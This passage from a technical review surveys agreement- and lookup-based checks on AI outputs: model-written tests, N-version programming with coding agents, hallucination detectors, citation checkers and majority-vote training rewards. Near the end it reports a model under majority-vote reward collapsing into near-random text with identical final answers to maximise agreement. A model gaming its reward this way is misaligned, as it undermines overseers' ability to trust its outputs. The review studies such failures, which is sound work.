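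This raised the share of correct tests to about 78% for both models. Only some of the gain in the final programs came from better selection, because the repairs also improved them. On a smaller set of problems, the much stronger DeepSeek-V3.2 improved only from 65.7% to 68.2%. Hu and colleagues also warn that if too few of the first tests are right, passing more of them no longer indicates a better program, and the rounds can reinforce errors.

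The tests are worse still if the model sees faulty code before it writes them. Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that such tests often repeated the code's faults and detected only 14% of them, significantly fewer than tests written independently. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only 2.98% of the tests that models wrote from faulty code failed on that code and passed on the corrected version. Many others passed on the faulty code and failed on the corrected version.

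*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example in Java. The faulty code compared a String with a StringBuilder, another type that holds text. Java's comparison returns false for these two types even when the text is identical. The model treated this behaviour as intended and wrote a test that required it. The paper also found that the share of code a test suite runs could indicate how well the suite finds bugs when the model wrote the tests from correct code, but not reliably when it wrote them from faulty code.

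A simple precaution is to have the model write the tests from the problem description before it sees any program. Agreement can also help remove bad tests. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) adapts CodeT's method to compare tests with many candidate programs and discard the tests that seem invalid. But, as with bug reports, the model may still misread the description the same way when it writes the tests and when it writes the programs.

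### Knight and Leveson's experiment

People who write programs separately can also make the same mistakes. N-version programming assumes they rarely do. Many reliability calculations make the stronger assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this stronger assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

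Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for part of a simple anti-missile system. The program reads radar points, evaluates 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and could not discuss the task. Each received 15 worked examples, and each finished program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

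The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, almost ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Some shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can calculate the angle at one of them. The points are on a line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of these cases. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher could not explain them.

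Supporters of N-version programming objected. Nearly five years later, Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped originate the method, and three of his former students. In the passages it quotes, the critics described the experiment as a casual classroom exercise with too little testing, on a task too small for the programs to differ much. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and said their own experiments had given different results.

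Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They also found no sign that the UCLA study cited against them had tested whether programs failed independently. A NASA study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, had tested this and also found that failures were not independent. Its development process was close to the one the critics recommended, so a casual process is unlikely to fully explain why failures were not independent.

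Voting greatly reduced failures in the experiment. According to the reply, a single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and a vote among three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the vote would have failed on only about one. Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers should not rely on calculations that assume independence, particularly for systems that lives depend on.

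For such systems, testing may not be able to show whether programs fail independently. According to the reply, American regulators expect critical aircraft systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level of reliability.

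### The same task for coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It used the 1986 specification, 15 worked examples and a 200-case entry test. Five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, ran 23 models. Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, which gave 69 combinations of agent, model and language. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed the entry test.

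The table compares the two experiments. Each used a million inputs, and the averages count failures on those inputs.

| | Students, 1986 | Agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 130 | 115 |
| Average failures of one program | about 700 | 387 |
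| Average failures of a vote of three | about 40 | 131 |

More of the agents' programs were perfect than in 1986, but voting helped them less. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three and found that voting cut the average number of failures by about two thirds, compared with about 94% in 1986. Even this overstates the benefit for a typical program, because one program failed 10,469 times and voting easily removed its failures, which the other two programs in the group seldom shared. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173 failures.

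Voting was much less effective against a mistake that many programs shared. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. A group of three therefore fails on these inputs if it includes at least two of the 18, as about 31% of groups do.

The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but sometimes a smaller circle contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, while a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains them all. If the given radius were 6, these programs would wrongly report that the points do not fit.

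Using different languages or agents did little to prevent shared failures. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 55% of those in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with about 63% of those in the same language. The figures were 55% for pairs from different agents and 65% for pairs from the same agent. All 11 Codex programs that passed the entry test never failed afterward, so any one of them would have done better than the average vote. Nobody could have known this from the entry test, because all 48 programs had passed it.

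Ron and colleagues consider their results strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful. The results show a benefit, but they come from a single specification and one program per combination. Most of the reduction in the average also comes from outvoting one bad program, which a larger acceptance test might well have excluded.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, using prompts that asked for a plain solution, step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional approach. The comparison included only programs that passed three basic tests.

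About 66% of the program pairs compared failed together significantly more often than independence would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, the share rose to 72%. Voting raised average reliability from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five.

Nogueira and colleagues also calculated how much voting would have gained if the failures had been independent. The table shows how much of that gain the actual votes achieved.

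| Programs in the vote | Vote of three | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| From the same model | 27% | 24% |
| From different models | 44% | 44% |
| In the same language | 37% | 37% |
| In different languages | 44% | 44% |
| From the same kind of prompt | 41% | 42% |
| From different kinds of prompt | 44% | 44% |

Varying the model helped most, varying the language helped less, and varying the prompt hardly helped. The choice of models also mattered. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, achieved 59% of the ideal gain with three programs and 69% with five. But the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 mini, scored 0.97 and GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98, so the strongest model may do better by itself, as with votes on mathematical problems.

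Programs that fail on different inputs can have the same underlying fault. In one problem, programs had to determine whether values on a grid were connected. The 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them relied on totals such as the size of the grid and ignored how the values were arranged. A test set that reveals several patterns of failure may therefore make the programs' faults seem more varied than they are.

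The study excluded problems that were very easy or very hard for the models, so its failure rates do not represent ordinary programming work. It also left out the largest frontier models. Its problems had clear specifications and a single correct behaviour. Nogueira and colleagues expect failures to be no more independent in larger projects with vaguer requirements.

### What running the programs adds to the vote

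Running programs makes it possible to count those that do the same thing as agreeing, even if their code differs. Jiang and colleagues compared voting on behaviour with voting on the code itself, after automatically removing differences in variable names and formatting. In three settings, the vote on code scored 90.9% to 95.7%, which was 1.8 to 3.1 points below the best vote on behaviour. Launer and colleagues compared functional majority voting with a method that measures how similar the programs' texts are. This text-similarity method, which is also called semantic voting but is unrelated to Jiang and colleagues' method of that name, raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 37.7% to 48.1%. GenCluster, which groups programs by their outputs, reached 52.7%, and functional majority voting did about as well as GenCluster or better.

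Running the programs also exposes crashes and endless loops, which a reader of the code might miss. A crash or endless loop is evidence of a fault only if the input was valid.

A vote still doesn't establish the intended output. In the median example, running the programs correctly shows that three return 3 and two return 2.5, but not which result is right. Instead of writing a whole test suite, a person can decide what the answer should be for only the inputs on which the programs differ. If nobody is available to decide, the system can fall back on a safe action. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and switched the signals to red whenever their results differed.

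Discarding programs that fail even an incomplete check makes the vote more reliable. Yoshiyama and colleagues filtered programs with a check, then applied functional majority voting to the rest. They tried checks ranging from one that accepted every program to the benchmark's full set of tests, and the vote became less accurate as the check let more wrong programs through.

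## Factual claims and citations

A computer can compare two programs by running them, but to measure agreement among written answers, a detector must first determine whether they mean the same thing. These detectors look for hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. They catch many errors that vary from sample to sample, but few that a model repeats. Looking up a claim can catch both kinds if a reliable record exists and the search finds it.

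### Comparing a passage with other samples

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) introduced an early method for detecting invented facts in longer texts. The method assumes that a model that has learned about a subject will give similar facts each time, while invented facts will vary. One version relies on yes-or-no questions.

1. Generate the passage that needs checking.
2. Use the same prompt to generate 20 more passages, with enough randomness for them to differ.
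3. Take each sentence of the first passage and ask a language model whether each of the 20 others supports it.
4. Score the sentence by the share of "no" answers. If 15 of the 20 passages do not support it, the score is 0.75, which suggests that the sentence is false.

Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 encyclopedia-style passages written by GPT-3. Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences and found errors in 73% of them. The method detected false sentences better than the probabilities GPT-3 had assigned to its own words. Current models make far fewer such errors, so the test gives little evidence of how the method performs when false sentences are rare.

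True sentences can also get bad scores, because another passage may leave the fact out. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had this problem with biographies, where one sample might describe a person's family and the next their profession. They broke each biography into single claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then had the original model answer every question three more times and compared the answers with the claim.

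### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues measure disagreement with semantic entropy. They sample ten answers to a question and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. If a share p₁ of the answers falls in the first group, p₂ in the second and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

This version is for models whose word probabilities are unavailable. The entropy is measured in nats when calculated with the natural logarithm. It is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and rises as they spread over more groups.

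One of the paper's examples is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The model sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect KRAS G12D. The table shows the entropy for several possible sets of ten answers.

| Ten sampled answers | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|
| Ten say G12D (wrong) | 0 |
| Nine say G12D (wrong), one says G12C (right) | 0.33 |
| Nine say G12C (right), one says G12D (wrong) | 0.33 |
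| Five say each | 0.69 |
| All ten differ | 2.30 |

In the second row, the entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.33. A detector that flags answers above 0.5 would miss this error. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch it, but would also flag the third row, where nine of the ten answers are right. No threshold can separate these two rows, because the formula uses only the sizes of the groups. If all ten answers are wrong in the same way, the entropy is zero, the lowest possible value.

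Grouping can also go wrong. A model asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Because the year alone does not imply the full date, the method put the answers in separate groups and wrongly reported uncertainty.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They measured how often a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, where 0.5 is chance. Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691, and a classifier trained on the model's internal states scored 0.687. They present semantic entropy as a way to detect arbitrary errors, which change with the random sampling, and say that it does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

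### Errors that a model repeats

How well these detectors work therefore depends on how many errors are arbitrary. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated the two kinds of error, calling an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. The table shows their results on science questions, on the same scale. Its last two columns are for a probe, a small classifier they trained on labelled examples to recognise errors from a model's internal states.

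| Model | Semantic entropy, varying errors | Semantic entropy, repeated errors | Probe, repeated errors | Probe with a second model, repeated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-12B | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The low scores for repeated errors follow partly from how Tan and colleagues defined them. They selected errors on which all the samples agreed, while some right answers vary between samples, so a repeated error can easily look more trustworthy than a right answer. More worryingly, across models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. As models improve, checking for agreement may therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

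The probes show that models' internal states contain some of the information needed to catch repeated errors. Using the probes requires labelled examples and access to those internal states, and companies that sell the use of a model usually do not provide that access.

Another recent test found agreement much less useful than the original studies had. *BEACON* (2026) combines 31 signals in one detector. On its benchmark, semantic entropy scored 0.595 and SelfCheckGPT-style comparisons scored 0.579, while the combined detector reached 0.825 in its best run. A benchmark chosen to test a new detector may favour it, but these results show that the 2024 score of 0.790 does not hold for every set of questions.

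### The limit of what agreement can reveal

A better formula for measuring agreement between a model's answers would probably not help much. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers per question and used a small language model to estimate how strongly each answer implied each of the others. Semantic entropy and similar methods are formulas applied to the resulting ten-by-ten grid. To estimate the best possible result, they trained a neural network on grids labeled by whether the model's answer was right. On two sets of factual questions and three open models, the best existing formula came close to the trained network.

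This is an estimate of the limit, not a proof, since a different network might find more in the same grids. The grids also record only how the answers relate to each other, so they omit anything a detector could learn by reading the answers themselves or consulting an outside source.

Adding answers from a second model raised the estimated limit, even when the second model was weaker. Xue and colleagues save computation by consulting the second model only when the first seems uncertain.

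- If the first model's answers agree closely, the system accepts the answer.
- If they disagree widely, the system rejects it.
- If agreement falls in between, the system samples ten answers from the second model and accepts the original answer only if the two sets match well enough.

Using Llama-3-70B as the second model on the best share of questions improved the detection score by 0.07 to 0.10. Keeping 95% of that gain still required consulting it on 72% to 86.5% of questions, because the system classed most questions as uncertain. The answers it skipped included the most consistent ones, so the second model never checks an error that the first model always repeats.

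Changing how a question is asked can sometimes expose an error that resampling misses. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models 1,433 questions that each combine several facts, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. They asked each question directly, then as a series of simpler ones, in this example about the founding members, their capitals and which capital is northernmost. If the two answers differed, the system replied "I don't know". This method detected errors better than standard measures of uncertainty, including on GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although breaking questions up hardly improved these two models' accuracy.

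Their main measure divides the number of correct answers on which the two methods agree by the number on which they disagree. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it exceeded 50 in some tests, which means the check accepted about 98% of correct answers (a) in those tests, but it doesn't measure the share of wrong answers the check accepts (f). The researchers also checked each breakdown by hand, whereas an ordinary user would have to trust the model's.

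### Mistakes that several models share

Comparing models helps only with errors they don't share, and studies seem to disagree about how many they share. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, by contrast, the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, which is why the models' vote was less accurate than the best single model.

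The two figures measure different things, because the 9.6% includes questions that the larger Llama model answered correctly, while the 87% counts only models that were wrong. Multiple-choice questions also offer only three wrong options, and one is often more tempting than the others. A second model is therefore most useful when it knows more than the first, and much less useful on questions that both get wrong.

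The law benchmark contains 305 multiple-choice questions and 737 that ask for a written answer. All 15 models answered the same 95 multiple-choice questions correctly, and only five questions were missed by every model. Models tended to avoid options such as "both" and "none of the above", even when those options were correct. Some of the hardest questions depended on a document missing from the prompt or on a court ruling issued after the models' training, and more votes from the same models cannot supply either.

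Seven of the ten hardest written questions were simple to look up: they asked only for the judge who wrote a particular ruling or the number of an article in a recent law. The models had no internet access and usually gave fluent answers with the wrong name or number. There was almost no correlation (0.08) between how directly an answer addressed the question and whether it was correct.

### False consensus among judges

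Developers often use a panel of models to judge whether claims are true, without giving the judges any evidence. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) uses the term "false consensus" for cases where every judge accepts the same false claim. A system that escalates a claim only when the judges disagree will never catch these errors.

Zhou and Lin tested three small open models as judges. They took true claims from FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, and made false ones by changing a number or a name. For each type of change, the judges assessed 300 true and 300 false claims. Zhou and Lin measured how often all three judges accepted the same false claim, excluding claims too hard for GPT-4o to detect. The judges unanimously accepted 15.9% of the remaining claims with a changed number, about three times the rate expected if their errors were independent. For changed names, the rate was only 3.1%, but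 this was 18 times the expected rate.

JuryProbe uses a sample of labelled claims to check whether a panel's agreement is safe to use. It marks the panel as high-risk if the panel meets three conditions.

- The average correlation between the judges' mistakes on false claims is above 0.15.
- False consensus is more than 1.5 times as common as independent errors would produce.
- A statistical test gives less than a 5% probability of seeing so much false consensus by chance.

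If the panel is high-risk, the same judges reconsider every claim that a majority accepted, using trusted evidence. Claims that the majority rejected stay rejected. Both sets of claims met the three conditions in all ten random divisions of the data. The table compares this rule (fourth row) with the alternatives.

| Rule | Changed number: false claims accepted | True claims accepted | Changed name: false claims accepted | True claims accepted |
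|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, no evidence | 42.7% | 58.1% | 11.9% | 63.9% |
| Unanimity, no evidence | 20.1% | 27.3% | 3.5% | 39.4% |
| Evidence only if judges disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% | 3.5% | 84.1% |
| Evidence for every majority acceptance | 0% | 58.1% | 0% | 63.9% |
| Evidence for every claim | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

For changed numbers, requiring unanimity gave no better evidence than requiring a majority. It accepted about half as many claims, both true and false, so a/f stayed at 1.4. For changed names, unanimity raised a/f from about 5 to 11.

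Evidence removed all the false acceptances, but the test conditions were close to ideal because each false claim differed from a true one by a single detail and the evidence contradicted it directly. Zhou and Lin's rule also wrongly rejects about 40% of the true claims because it never rechecks a claim it has rejected. However, it needed evidence for only 50% of the claims in the number test and 38% in the name test. Checking every claim is better when evidence is easy to get.

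The diagnosis is used only to decide whether to check every acceptance, which the rule requires once a panel is marked as high-risk. Zhou and Lin stress that passing does not certify a panel as safe. When they gradually replaced the false claims used for testing with other kinds, a panel that had passed accepted up to 42.9% of the new false claims.

Evidence can make judges less careful. A majority of the judges accepted 1.3% of self-contradictory claims when they had no evidence and 13.8% when they had it. The judges probably compared each claim with the evidence and overlooked the contradiction within the claim.

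### What a lookup can settle about a citation

Citations are a good test case for lookups because large public databases list most scholarly works. A model may cite a work that doesn't exist, get the details of a real work wrong, or cite a real work that doesn't support the claim.

A matching record in a database shows that a cited work exists, but a missing record is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because no database is complete. A program can also compare the citation's title, authors, year and journal with the record, though genuine references often differ slightly from it, for example when an early version of a paper has a different date from the published one. A lookup can supply the work's text, but a person or a model still has to read it to judge whether it supports the claim.

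The law benchmark shows how much this last step matters. A model judge examined 5,140 references to specific laws and rulings in the models' written answers. It found that 53.2% were correct, 45.2% cited a real source that did not support the statement, and 1.6% cited a source that did not exist. A program that checked only whether sources existed would therefore have caught about 3% of the bad citations. Legal experts who checked a sample agreed with the judge 91% of the time on whether an answer contained a bad citation.

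Zhou and Lin used SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with published abstracts, to test whether models can make this judgement. A panel of larger judges, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, accepted 44 of 190 false claims when given no evidence, 21 of them unanimously. Sending the accepted claims back with the full abstract reduced the number of false claims accepted to two.

Those judges were given the right abstract. When Zhou and Lin instead used a simple keyword search to find evidence for the smaller judges, it found a relevant sentence for only 30% of the false claims when it returned one sentence, and 44% when it returned three. False acceptances still fell from 21.1% to about 2%, but acceptances of true claims also fell, from 59.5% to between 29.5% and 32.6%. The judges apparently rejected claims when the search found nothing useful, which would explain much of the drop in false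 acceptances.

### How reference checkers perform

Automatic reference checkers have the same difficulty with missing records. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. Their manual check had found 71 genuine references and 33 with problems, including invented works, wrong authors and identifiers that led nowhere.

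| Tool | Problem references caught, of 33 | Missed | Genuine references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 1 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 2 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 4 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 9 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 15 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged half of the genuine references, so more than half of its warnings were wrong. But of the 36 references it passed, 35 were genuine. Badalova and Mayr attribute the false alarms to gaps in the databases, incomplete records and mistakes in extracting references from PDF files. HalluCiteChecker, for example, searches three databases that mainly cover computer science and related fields. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problems came from one document, so the ranking of the tools could easily change.

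Many tools compare several details and combine them into one score. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, tested a tool that searches Semantic Scholar, an index of over 200 million papers, and scores each detail from 0 to 100. The total is

0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal.

The tool labels a reference as verified if its total is 80 or more, as a partial match if it is 60 to 79, and as probably invented if it is lower. The test used 100 invented or corrupted references that had passed peer review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The tool labeled 66 as probably invented and 28 as partial matches, and wrongly verified six.

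All six had titles that closely matched a real paper's. If the tool cannot find a detail in the reference, it uses the title's score instead. Two of the six had an exact title, one matching author in three and no journal. Each scored 60 for the title, 8.3 for the authors and 15 for the missing journal, and passed with a total of 83.3. Two others had no author names that the tool could read, so it judged them almost entirely by their titles. Yet the authors were the best clue in this test, because invented references often had convincing titles but their authors seldom matched the real paper's. Giving the authors more weight would probably have caught several of the six.

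Because every reference in the test was bad, the result says nothing about false alarms. A tool that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

Most flags are false alarms when invented references are rare. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) searched databases for the titles of references cited in 17,842 papers from language-technology conferences. They flagged a reference if they found no similar title, then checked 2,950 papers with flagged references by hand. Of these, 295 contained at least one reference they could not match to a real work.

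| Flagged references in a paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed invention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 5.5% |
| 2 | 526 | 14.4% |
| 3 | 91 | 40.7% |
| 4 or more | 77 | 76.6% |

A single flag usually came from a mistake in reading the PDF or matching the title. Such mistakes rarely happen several times in one paper, so several flags are much stronger evidence. But 123 of the 295 papers had only one flag, and a journal that investigated only papers with several flags would miss those 123.

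One of these papers cited an article on language learning that does not exist, with a link to a real article on a different subject. A program that checked only whether the link worked would have accepted the citation.

### Asking a model or looking it up

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has the closest comparison between asking a model whether a reference is real and looking it up. It compares the judgments of several models with those of the paper's own system, which searches the web and then, if necessary, scholarly databases. The table covers 2,889 genuine and 467 bad references from real manuscripts; *a* is the share of genuine references accepted, and *f* is the share of bad ones accepted.

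| Method | a | f | a/f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74% | 80% | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89% | 82% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 22% | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 25% | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Search system | 95% | 5% | 19 |

Approval by Mixtral or Llama was almost no help in identifying genuine references. About 86% of all references in the test were genuine, compared with about 87% of those Llama approved and more than 99% of those the search system approved.

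The models' judgements also depended heavily on the test set. In a second set, GPT-5.2 accepted all 3,586 genuine references, which Shi and colleagues had taken from clean official records. But it rejected almost half of the genuine references in the real manuscripts, perhaps because authors format references less neatly. Shi and colleagues also told chat versions of such models to search, but the models did not do so reliably, and it was hard to tell what evidence they had used to reach a verdict.

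These models gave one verdict per reference, so the comparison does not show what repeated questions would add. Neralla and colleagues describe an earlier method that repeatedly asks a model who wrote a work it has cited and checks whether the answers agree. If they differ, the model may have invented the work. This could expose many inventions, because a made-up paper has no real author list for the model to reproduce. The method would probably also reject genuine but obscure papers whose authors the model has not learned, and accept invented ones for which it repeats the same names. A search avoids both problems as long as its databases are complete, and it can find papers published after the model's training.

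In ordinary use, though, even a good search flags mostly genuine references. According to a study that Badalova and Mayr describe, an estimated 0.39% of the references in papers posted to the preprint site arXiv in 2025 were invented. At that rate, 10,000 references would include 39 invented ones. With the error rates that Shi and colleagues measured, their system would flag 37 of these, along with about 514 genuine references. Only 7% of the flagged references would be invented, compared with two of the roughly 9,450 that passed. An editor could therefore accept that the references that pass exist, but would have to check the flagged ones by hand, about two in a typical paper with 39 references. Neither step would show whether the cited works support the claims.

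## Votes and external checks as training rewards

Developers use both external checks and majority votes as rewards when training reasoning models. Accepting a wrong output, such as an invented reference, does more harm in training than in editing, because it also makes the model more likely to produce the same kind of output again. Majority votes are attractive because they need no answer key, but they can reinforce a model's own errors.

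### From a check to a reward

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward. A verifiable reward depends on whether the output passes an external check or matches a reference answer.

1. The model answers each problem in a batch several times.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The program subtracts the average reward for that problem from each answer's reward, and usually divides the result by the standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage, which is positive for answers that did better than average.
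4. A training step adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If every answer to a problem gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the problem adds nothing to the update.

Test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, changes only the second step. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers to each problem and used the most frequent one as the label. They trained the model on 32 of the samples, rewarding those that matched the label. The method is called "test-time" because the model trains on the same questions it will have to answer, without seeing the correct answers.

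### How a wrong majority grows

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRUER*, describe an example in which 32 answers are sampled for one problem. Eighteen share the same wrong answer, ten are correct, and four give other wrong answers. Rewards based on correct labels would give each correct answer an advantage of about +1.48 and each wrong answer −0.67. A majority-vote reward instead gives each of the 18 matching wrong answers +0.88 and every other answer, including the correct ones, −1.13.

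The next table shows this problem over three updates, under the illustrative assumption that each update multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by 1.5.

| Updates | Wrong majority, vote reward | Correct answer, vote reward | Correct answer, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 31% | 31% |
| 1 | 66% | 24% | 41% |
| 2 | 74% | 18% | 51% |
| 3 | 81% | 13% | 61% |

If a vote is used only to select an answer and the majority is wrong, another method can still find the correct answer among the minority. Training on that vote makes correct answers rarer, so a later check has fewer of them to choose from.

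### Gains without an answer key

Despite this risk, TTRL raised accuracy substantially on most of the benchmarks that Zuo and colleagues tried. The table shows the accuracy of a single answer before and after training on each benchmark's own questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
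| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The trained models also did better than a majority vote by the original models, even though that vote had supplied the first labels. On MATH-500, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with votes worked nearly as well as training it with the correct answers. Training on one benchmark improved the model's results on others, so it did not merely memorise its majority answers.

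Some of the gain probably came from cleaner output. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones, so it was probably failing easy problems for reasons other than their difficulty, such as running on without a clear final answer. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, the average fell to 624 tokens and accuracy rose to 71.2%.

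Zuo and colleagues also point out that a wrong label can still produce many correct rewards. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer used as the label was correct for only 37% of problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from the wrong label and correctly received zero reward.

This figure overstates the quality of the reward. Suppose five of 32 answers share a wrong answer, two are correct, and the other 25 are all different and wrong. The vote gives the right reward to those 25, or 78% of the answers, but every positive reward goes to a wrong answer. Shen and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 problems. Reward accuracy stayed around 94%, but late in training 82% of the reward errors were rewards for wrong answers.

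### Improvement followed by collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on separate competition problems. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. With two of the training sets, it matched the peak accuracy of a model trained with correct labels. However, longer training can undo these gains.

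The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. With majority-vote rewards, accuracy at first rose as fast as with correct labels, peaked after about 400 to 600 updates, and then fell sharply. Training with correct labels continued to improve the model. The majority-vote reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Identical answers always match the majority, so they receive the highest possible reward.

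Accuracy did not collapse when the model trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model settled on one answer to each problem, after which the rewards no longer varied and training had little further effect. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a large training set is riskier because the model keeps encountering new problems, and giving the same answer to all of them becomes an easy way to increase agreement.

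They tried three ways to prevent the collapse.

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small labelled set. Holding out 1% of DAPO was enough to find a good stopping point for the other test sets too.
- They took the votes from the original model and kept those labels fixed. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy.
- They trained on only the easiest third of the problems. The model kept improving through three passes over them, and its accuracy became comparable to that from training on the whole set with correct labels. The agreement among the model's answers was enough to identify easy problems, so this needed no answer key.

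### Results from later runs

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, ran TTRL with five small models on six benchmarks. They reported accuracy at the end of training instead of at its peak, since a user without labels cannot know when the peak occurs. Of the 30 runs, 23 ended more accurate than the original model, four ended less accurate, and three collapsed.

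Two of the three collapses were on AIME 2025, with models that started below 1%. The largest measured loss was on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, where Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 39.5% to 10.9%, about what random guessing among ten options would score. Larger samples would not reliably prevent such failures, because they cannot correct a wrong answer that the model favours.

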